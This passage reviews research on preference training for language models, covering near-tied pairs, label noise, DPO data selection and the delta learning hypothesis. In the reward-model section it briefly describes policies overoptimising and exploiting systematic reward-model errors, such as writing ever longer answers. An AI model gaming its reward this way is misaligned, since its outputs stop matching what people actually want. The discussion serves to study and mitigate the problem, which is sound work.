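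Later work has looked for other causes of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair also affects related responses in other pairs and can interfere with their training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the problem to a few outlier tokens (words or parts of words) whose likelihood collapses, which lowers the likelihood of the whole response.

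In *ComPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test than CHES. They class a pair as noisy if the reference model gives its two responses nearly the same log-likelihood. Dropping these pairs made little difference on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The win rate, adjusted for judges' preference for long answers, went from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A response's likelihood is a poor guide to its quality, since a model can assign the same likelihood to a right and a wrong answer.

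The team then used 100 of the noisy pairs differently, trying many small random changes to the model's output layer and moving towards those that made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This method rules out steps that make both responses less likely. The win rates rose to 35.8% and 26.2% in the best of five runs, so the discarded pairs apparently contained some usable information. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Mistral model did worse than with ordinary DPO (10.5% against 14.4%), which Chen and colleagues attribute to its shorter answers.

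### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The loss for a reward model has the same form as the DPO loss, so near-tied pairs also start with a weight of 0.5. If the reward model averages well over similar pairs, it correctly learns to give equally good responses nearly equal scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that reward models in practice fit their labels only loosely, and that this protects RLHF from the runaway margins of DPO.

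But training then pushes the policy toward responses with high scores, and among good responses a high score may mostly reflect error. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to quality. If the true rewards of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores one point higher is truly better by 0.8 points on average. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is better by 0.14 points on average, and the other 0.86 points are error.

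Random errors mainly waste training. Systematic errors do more harm because the policy can exploit them repeatedly. For example, if the reward model has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers, the policy can write answers longer than any the annotators saw. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that PPO and DPO are both prone to overoptimisation, in which a policy fits the errors in what it has learned from a fixed dataset. That analysis covers errors in general. Near-ties should make the problem worse, but this is inferred from the arithmetic above and has not been shown by experiment.

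Ties have a more direct effect in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a model solves a maths problem in all eight attempts, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the rewards provide no gradient. The same happens if all eight attempts fail. As the model improves, more prompts stop contributing because it solves them on every attempt.

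Rewards that are almost equal can cause more trouble than exact ties. In GRPO, four responses with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92 have advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the difference of 0.02 is just reward-model error, GRPO turns it into a full-sized training signal. Some versions of GRPO avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

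### Why a close comparison can be the most informative

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about a model's unknown parameters with a quantity called Fisher information, and by that measure near-ties look valuable. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as how detailed and how brief it is. Let z be the list of differences between the two responses' features. The Fisher information from one comparison is then

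p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins, and z zᵀ is a table of the products of the feature differences. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.105 for the sky answers. A comparison with a predictable winner reveals little, because the result would have been the same under many different weights.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) build on this idea to choose which pairs annotators should label. Their method favours pairs whose winner is uncertain and skips those whose winner is already clear, even if the size of the gap is not. It used labels more efficiently than existing methods on real and synthetic datasets. Close pairs matter in their work because they aim to predict the winner of every pair. A developer who doesn't mind which of two good birthday messages wins has less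 reason to pay for those labels.

This seems to contradict the rest of the section, in which near-tied pairs teach little and can do harm. The answer lies in the other factor, z zᵀ, which grows with the square of the difference between the responses. Suppose detail and brevity each have a true weight of 1, which the learner doesn't know. The last column adds up the information about the two weights:

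| Pair | Difference in detail | Difference in brevity | Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| Different but almost equally good | 2 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.90 |
| Clear winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

The near-copies and the two different answers have the same reward gap, and annotators would split 52.5% to 47.5% on both pairs. But the different answers provide about 760 times as much information as the near-copies and nine times as much as the pair with a clear winner. Choices between the different answers show how much brevity people will give up for more detail, while the clear winner is both more detailed and briefer, so choosing it doesn't require that trade-off.

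These figures assume that each label is a fair draw from the true preference. Even then, a single label on the two different answers is almost a coin flip, so the learner can recover the preference only by averaging over several votes or many similar pairs. If DPO fits each label separately, it treats a 52.5% preference as certain and loses that information. Biased tie-breaking also does the most damage on these pairs. Suppose annotators lean towards longer answers and pick the more detailed one 65% of the time. A learner that has the weight of detail right will then estimate the weight of brevity at about 0.73 instead of 1, and more labels of the same kind will only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

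## Are near-tied pairs harmful, or are they the most useful ones?

Published experiments seem to contradict each other. Some teams got better models by discarding the hardest pairs, and others by training mostly on them. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". The pairs that people struggle to rank are often not the ones that a language model is slow to learn. Several of the experiments also concern labels that look wrong rather than doubtful.

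### Adding wrong labels on purpose

The most controlled evidence of harm comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). To know the correct label for every pair, the researchers trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a smaller language model of 770 million parameters and grouped the responses at random into pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the small model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses above those from before DPO. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogues from Anthropic.

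Their best-known result is that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, which happens only when more than 40% of the labels are already wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowers it by less than 10 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, and only completely random labels made it worse.

Real datasets probably sit on the gentler part of this curve, or near its edge. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published error rates for preference labels, most of which lie between 20% and 40%. In their own simulations, if annotators err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 20% to 25% of the labels are wrong in the summary task and 25% to 30% in the dialogue task. These estimates assume that the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, as the team also assumes when it converts scores into probabilities.

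Injected errors differ from natural near-ties because a random flip is as likely to affect the two explanations of the blue sky as the two birthday messages. The team therefore also tried errors that become more common as the gap shrinks. At the same noise rate, the type of error made no significant difference, but this doesn't really show that a wrong label on a near-tie does as much damage as one on a clear pair. To reach 40% noise in the summary task, the team had to make the simulated annotator so erratic that it mislabelled 37% of pairs with a gap of 2 and 49% of pairs with a gap of 0.1, which is close to random flipping. At 20% noise, the figures are 10% and 47%, so the two types of error do differ, but at that level no type of noise does much harm.

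In an experiment from the same work, the team filtered out near-ties by keeping only pairs in which the better response had at least an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model (a gap of about 1.4 or more). That removed over half the data. The filter improved win rates at every noise rate and on both tasks when errors depended on the gap, but it didn't help when errors were random.

The filter discards near-ties in both cases, so closeness alone can't explain the improvement. Removing near-ties helped when their labels were much less accurate than the rest, but not when they were about as accurate, though the loss of data may have hidden a small benefit in the random case. A threshold of 99% hurt in every setting because too little data remained. A real developer would do worse than the team at any threshold, since no developer has a filter that is right by definition.

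Im and Li reach a compatible result mathematically. They consider a choice between two fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", and represent each prompt as a point on a sphere. Prompts for which "yes" is better form one cluster, and prompts for which "no" is better form another. Prompts in the region between the clusters are the near-ties. Suppose a share ε of N labels is wrong. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as

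ε ≤ 1/2 − O( (2 + γ)/γ · √(log N / N) )

where γ measures how tightly packed each cluster is, and O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Below this limit, the guaranteed accuracy doesn't depend on ε at all, so a dataset with 30% wrong labels can have the same guarantee as a clean one.

The limit is stricter when clusters are loose, because more prompts fall between them. When γ falls from 2 to 0.2, the factor (2 + γ)/γ rises from 2 to 11. Ignoring the logarithm, the developer then needs about 30 times as many pairs to tolerate the same noise. The result holds for random flips and, with small corrections, for errors that depend on the gap. Long free-form answers are very different from a choice between two words, so the formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It still suggests why near-ties with unreliable labels cause more trouble in a small dataset than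 in a large one.

### Pairs that a model is slow to learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that difficult pairs do harm even when their labels are correct. They call a pair difficult if a model takes a long time to learn it during DPO training. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4. The pairs reached this point in much the same order across 40 runs with four models and different training data.

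Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so the team used a substitute. They trained a model on half of the dataset, computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and averaged the losses over three random splits. The averages of the two measures had a correlation above 0.92.

The team got better results by leaving out the pairs with the highest loss and training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a method they call Selective DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The order of the easy pairs hardly mattered, so the improvement came from leaving out the hard ones. Unadjusted win rates rose even more, and the team acknowledges that the method favours longer responses.

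They explain the result by the model's capacity. In tests with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a smaller, cleaner dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. If this trend continues, there would be little reason to drop difficult pairs when training today's much larger models, but results from three small models aren't enough to show that it does.

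Most of these difficult pairs are probably not near-ties. In an appendix, the team compared easy, medium and difficult pairs using two outside scorers, GPT-4 and ArmoRM, an openly available reward model. The groups' score gaps overlapped so much that they barely predicted difficulty. The published examples also suggest that difficult pairs need not be near-ties. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs of medium difficulty include a sum of two very large numbers and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. In these pairs, one answer is clearly better, but the model may not be capable enough to identify it.

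In one of the most difficult pairs, the user asks the model to add punctuation to a sentence. The rejected response is the punctuated sentence, while the chosen response adds a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. This looks like a flipped label, and the team says the most difficult group probably contains several flipped labels.

They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't prevent the drop in performance. But this is a weak test, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would leave three quarters wrong. Flipping only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores raised the length-adjusted win rates by less than one point. That is better evidence for their view, though it depends on ArmoRM detecting the errors.

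Dropping difficult pairs can also hurt performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

### Training on the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend choosing pairs with small margins. The weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin m grows, so they argue that the model should learn the most per training step from these pairs.

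To find such pairs, they used a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO and computed its implicit reward margin for every pair in four datasets. They kept the lowest 10% and trained other models on them. One was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, which they scored by its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The other was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, which they tested on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known winners. All numbers are percentages:

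| Dataset | DPO, lowest 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs | Reward model, lowest 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

In the DPO experiments, even a random tenth of the pairs came close to matching the full dataset, and on Skywork it did better. Selecting the pairs added about one point over the random tenth. Selection mattered more for the reward models, where it added between one and four points. Despite the overall gain, the reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs was weak at reasoning. It scored 61% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 63% for a random tenth and 84% for the full dataset.

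The selected pairs are probably not near-ties. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, lowest first, so a pair with a margin of −5, where the selecting model confidently prefers the rejected response, comes before a pair with a margin of zero. If that model disagreed with even 10% of the labels, every selected pair would be one where it prefers the rejected response, and most near-ties would be left out. The experiment therefore mostly tests pairs whose labels the model contradicts. The gradient argument doesn't cover these pairs, because it assumes that well-labelled pairs have margins of zero or more.

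In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead measured closeness with outside scores. They scored each response by its similarity to a GPT-4o answer, then computed the average and variance of the scores for each prompt. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance and split the rest by average score. They preferred the third with good responses and fairly similar scores.

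Training Llama-3-8B with DPO on this third of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.2% for the full dataset, 13.5% for a random third and 8.6% for the third with the widest spread. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, the same third reached 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset.

These results support near-ties less than they appear to. The preferred third excludes only the widest spreads, so many of its pairs have moderate gaps. When the team selected the third with the lowest variance and ignored quality, SimPO reached only 6.3%, not far above the 4.9% for a random third. Selecting on quality alone gave 4.8%. Oddly, neither criterion works alone, although the two work well together. Training on a random third barely improved on the untrained model's 4.0%, so the SimPO runs may have been unusually sensitive to their settings.

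The advantage also shrank in other settings. With Mistral-7B and DPO, every subset and the full dataset scored between 6.7% and 7.2%. When the team replaced its similarity scores with GPT-4's ratings, which are also the source of UltraFeedback's labels, the preferred third scored 16.3% with SimPO, below the full dataset. This may be because pairs that the labeller itself rated closely have the least reliable labels.

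### How far apart should the two answers be?

Developers who generate their own responses can choose the gap between the chosen and rejected ones. A common recipe is to sample five responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. With more samples, the best response gets better and the gap gets wider. But Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that as the number of samples per prompt increased from 5 to 200, models trained on best-versus-worst pairs stopped improving or got worse.

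To find out why, the team sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. The scores for each prompt roughly followed a normal distribution with mean µ and standard deviation σ (not the sigmoid function). From each prompt's responses, the team picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and those nearest to µ, µ ± σ and µ ± 2σ. They then built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset.

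The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the datasets whose chosen response was at µ + 2σ. Only the rejected response changes from row to row:

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ + σ | 15.9% | 34.6% | 11.2% | 21.9% |
| µ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| µ − σ | 18.9% | 47.7% | 17.5% | 30.5% |
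| µ − 2σ | 19.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Worst of 200 | 14.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 30.9% |

All four models did best when the rejected response was at µ − 2σ. But for the two Llama models, anything from µ down to µ − 2σ worked about equally well. The clear losses came when the rejected response was at either end of the range.

At the narrow end, both responses are among the model's best and the pair is closest to a tie. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the one at µ + 2σ, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model couldn't learn to separate them. They report that none of the 84 models was worse after DPO than before, so training on near-ties was mostly wasted. This is milder than the collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues produced by training on pairs of similar refusals.

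Pairs with the widest gap, best versus worst, gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which the team takes as a sign of overfitting. A related explanation is that the DPO gradient gives a pair almost no weight once its margin is large, so the model soon learns almost nothing from a rejected response that is very easy to recognise. The worst of 200 samples may also be a failure that the model would almost never produce in use.

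The team's remedy is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for µ − 2σ. In a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that this makes little difference, at least for Llama. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1% with this method and 42.0% with best-versus-worst pairs. With a second reward model, Skywork, win rates similarly rose and then levelled off.

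A pair's usefulness depends on the size of the gap and also on how much the two responses differ in ways unrelated to quality. Suppose the better explanation of the blue sky also uses headings and a cheerful tone. DPO makes all of these features more likely, because one label isn't enough to tell which of them led to the preference. *DCRM* (2025), short for "distance-calibrated reward margin", therefore weighs the reward gap against the irrelevant differences between the responses. A pair scores well if the gap is large and the responses are otherwise similar.

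On this measure, a good rejected response would be the same explanation with one mistake in the physics. A bad answer in a completely different style would be a poorer choice, even with an equally large reward gap. But likelihood displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly, so training on a pair with a high DCRM score could still make the chosen response less likely.

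### What audits of existing datasets find

Most developers who use public data can't choose the gap between the two answers and have to work with the pairs they find. Djuhera and colleagues found that their reward model contradicted 20–30% of the labels in four open DPO datasets, but fewer in a fifth dataset, which consists of programming tasks. A syntax error or a missing feature is probably easier to spot.

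The datasets also differ in how close their pairs are. In HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, most reward differences were near zero. Training on it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.09 to only 50.44, while TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, raised it to 53.96. This fits the view that models learn little from near-ties. But HelpSteer is also small, and about 35% of its prompts were of average or poor quality, so the small gain can't be attributed to near-ties alone.

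Lee, Kim and colleagues give an example of a pair with close ratings and a wrong label. A prompt in UltraFeedback asks for only the name of the person who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to the correct answer, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 to a response that says "Cher" and then adds an unrelated question and answer about a poem. The ratings alone make the two responses look nearly tied, but GPT-4 failed to recognise that one is right and the other is wrong.

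Djuhera and colleagues used their audit to build a cleaner dataset from all five sources. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written and the reward model gave the chosen response a reasonably high score, above that of the rejected one. The new dataset had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. Replacing TuluDPO with it raised the average score from 53.96 to 54.16 for Llama and from 59.56 to 60.48 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

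The team then added 17,000 maths and programming pairs whose labels matched the reward model's scores, plus 3,000 information-seeking or reasoning pairs with weaker prompts. The averages rose to 56.04 and 62.05. This final version, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested. For Llama, the filter gained 0.2 points and the extra 20,000 pairs gained 1.9, so the mix of tasks mattered much more than removing contradicted labels. The filter results still show that a developer can discard many such pairs without lowering scores on average, although two of the smaller models did slightly worse on the first version than on TuluDPO.

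None of these filters required a minimum gap, so a near-tie stayed in the dataset if the reward model's preference matched the label. UltraMix is therefore evidence about labels that the reward model contradicts, but it doesn't show what would happen if the team had also removed near-ties.

### Do the findings conflict?

Apart from the audit, the experiments differ in how they define a hard pair, where the labels come from and who judges the trained model:

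| Study | What makes a pair hard | Source of the labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Small gap in reward-model scores | The same reward model, with errors added | The same reward model |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | High loss under models trained on the rest of the dataset | The original dataset | ArmoRM, then LLM judges |
| Qi and colleagues | Low implicit margin under a separate DPO model | The original dataset | RewardBench labels and GPT-4o |
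| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Small variance of outside scores | The original dataset | LLM judges, including GPT-4o |
| Xiao and colleagues | Small gap in reward-model scores | The same reward model | An LLM judge |

The experiments that measured the gap with outside scores mostly agree, and none of them shows that the closest pairs are the most useful. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from the narrowest gaps and weaker ones from the widest. Lee, Kim and colleagues also got their worst results from the widest third when they trained Llama with DPO. Their good results with fairly similar responses came from a middle range of gaps, where the chosen responses were also better. Gao, Alon and Metzler improved their models by removing pairs with small gaps, but only where those pairs had the worst labels.

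The choice of judge could have inflated some of the results. The noise experiments used the same reward model to define the right answer, filter the pairs and score the outcome, so their win rates measure agreement with that model, which may not match what people want. Lee, Kim and colleagues selected responses that resembled GPT-4o's, then used GPT-4o to grade some of the trained models. However, they got similar gains when they used ArmoRM to select responses, so a preference by GPT-4o for responses like its own can't fully explain the improvement.

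Gao, Li and colleagues chose to keep half of UltraFeedback after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval questions they used for the final comparison. This probably inflates Selective DPO's results somewhat. But Selective DPO also did better than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, which has different questions (17.0% against 10.4% for Mistral, and 24.1% against 15.9% for Llama). The audit is the least exposed to this problem, because most of its benchmarks have fixed answers or run the model's code.

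One conflict remains. Gao, Li and colleagues discard the half of the data with the lowest margins, while Qi and colleagues keep only the lowest tenth. Their measures are closely related: the DPO loss on a pair falls as its margin rises, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss also ranks them from lowest to highest margin.

The models used to select pairs may explain part of this. Gao, Li and colleagues used models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a label that conflicts with such a model's prediction is inconsistent with the rest of the data, as a flipped label would be. Qi and colleagues used a model with a different training history. A label that conflicts with that model's prediction may be correct and reflect a preference the model never learned, which could make the pair worth training on.

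On UltraFeedback, which both teams used, the case for dropping low-margin pairs is stronger. Selective DPO beat training on the full dataset by 6.7 points with Llama-3-8B, while training on the lowest-margin tenth only matched the full dataset with Tulu 3. Qi and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. In their DPO experiments, their version of Selective DPO had no better length-adjusted win rates than random selection on any of the four datasets. In their reward-model experiments, it beat random selection on all four by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but scored below the lowest-margin tenth each time. However, they gave it only 10% of the pairs, and Gao, Li and colleagues had already found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as including a measure of reward-model uncertainty, which the original doesn't have. A fairer test would train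 the same model on the same share of the data, chosen by each method, and neither team reports one.

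## Does a good chosen response matter more than a wide quality gap?

A developer can widen the quality gap with a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. A better chosen response could help because it widens the gap or because it gives the model a better answer to learn from. In 2025, two research teams tried to separate these effects. Both started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that a wide enough gap can make up for mediocre answers.

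### Better chosen responses at a fixed gap

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model and ranked them from best to worst. They then trained the model with DPO on different pairings. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The gap is the difference between the average reward scores, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-adjusted:

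| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
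| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

When the chosen response was always the best one, tripling the quality gap added only 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected response was always the worst one, a better chosen response added up to 10.7 points but also doubled the gap. Best-over-low and low-over-worst pairs allow a fairer comparison because their gaps are nearly equal (4.0 and 3.6). Training on them gave win rates of 34.5% and 25.8%, respectively.

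The team then built six datasets to separate the two effects more carefully. With the gap held near 3.5, raising the chosen responses' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the gap held near 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1 points. When the team replaced only the rejected responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points.

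These steps differ in size, so it helps to divide each gain by the change in reward score. A one-point improvement in the chosen responses was worth 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while a one-point wider gap was worth 0.3 to 0.9. (At a fixed gap the rejected responses improve too, so the first figure is really the value of a better pair.)

In these six datasets, the quality of the chosen responses also mattered more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The results in the table above are more mixed. High-over-worst has poorer chosen responses than best-over-high but a wider gap, and it did better on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the order was mostly reversed.

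All of this depends on how the reward model scores quality. Pan and colleagues defend using it with a test on 10,000 prompts for which the reward model and an LLM judge ranked the responses differently. DPO worked better with the responses the reward model selected. The reward model is therefore useful for selecting data, though its scores may still differ from people's preferences.

### When DPO behaves like supervised fine-tuning

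Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to focus on the chosen response. Suppose the chosen responses stay fixed, while the rejected response is a fresh sample from the model at every training step. For small β, the weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient stays close to 0.5, so every rejected response gets pushed down about equally hard. Averaged over the model's own samples, these pushes cancel:

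Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to one. This leaves a push towards the chosen responses and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. The result is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

The experimental results agreed with the theory. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods stayed within one point of each other on every other benchmark.

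But ordinary DPO on fixed best-over-worst pairs did better than either method on those other benchmarks. It beat the version with fresh rejected responses by 2.8 points on MMLU, 2.9 on IFEval and 4.2 on TruthfulQA, though it scored about a point lower on AlpacaEval 2. The model apparently learned something from the bad answers that it didn't learn from imitation.

In another experiment, the team replaced 10% of the pairs with new ones that compared the original chosen response with the best of eight responses from the model itself. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the original chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were of medium quality. Both answers in the new pairs were presumably quite good, so a pair doesn't need a terrible rejected response to be useful.

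### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap a "delta". When a pair's chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, imitating that response should hurt the model, or at best do nothing. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some of these pairs will still make the model better than the chosen responses.

The first test used UltraFeedback without any responses from models that ranked close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

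They then ran an experiment in which "quality" simply meant the number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. The team trained it on responses with a known number of headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
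| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, while training it to prefer three headings to two made it write far more than it had ever seen in training. In one published example, it put nearly every word in bold. The model could learn from the pairs to add headings, but not how many to write. When both responses in a pair had three headings, there was no difference to learn from, and the number of headings it wrote hardly changed.

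Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to give much better answers than the chosen responses in its training data. They point out that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy reproduces the chosen responses. But they used a β of 0.1, at which the optimal policy exaggerates the differences between the chosen responses and the reference model's. For example, if a useful feature appears in 50% of the chosen responses and 40% of the reference model's, the optimal policy includes it in 97% of its responses.

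Geng and colleagues also tested real answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so no chosen response could be better than what the model already produced. Its average score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own responses lowered it to 62.7.

This experiment is close to a mirror image of Pan and colleagues' version of DPO. There the rejected responses came from the model and roughly cancelled out. Here the chosen responses came from the model, so most of the improvement probably came from moving away from the weaker model's answers. (The cancellation is only approximate, because the team used the model's most likely words instead of random samples.)

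### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, built their preference data from strong models' responses and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring alone cost about $10,000. For their own version, they kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without judging any of the pairs.

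GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. Yet DPO on the new pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while DPO on the Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. The 0.4-point lead means little because both teams picked their best run from several random seeds.

The 3B model was better than the student at math, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the student's 31.2, so the student's improvement to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval provides clearer evidence for the hypothesis because the 3B model scored lower than the student there, 64.0 against 71.3, yet training on its answers raised the student's score to 78.6.

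Other teams have since found similar effects. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from models that all performed worse than it did. The best single source of pairs raised the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8B Nemotron model to prefer the mathematical reasoning of a weak 7B model over that of a 3B model. This worked about as well as training on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

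### When preferring the strongest model's answers hurts

To find out how wide the quality gap must be, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair supplied the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and the team measured the gap as the difference between the two models' average scores.

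Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55, after which the results levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. One exception was the dataset with chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which helped less than its gap would suggest. Geng and colleagues think those responses were too far below the student's level.

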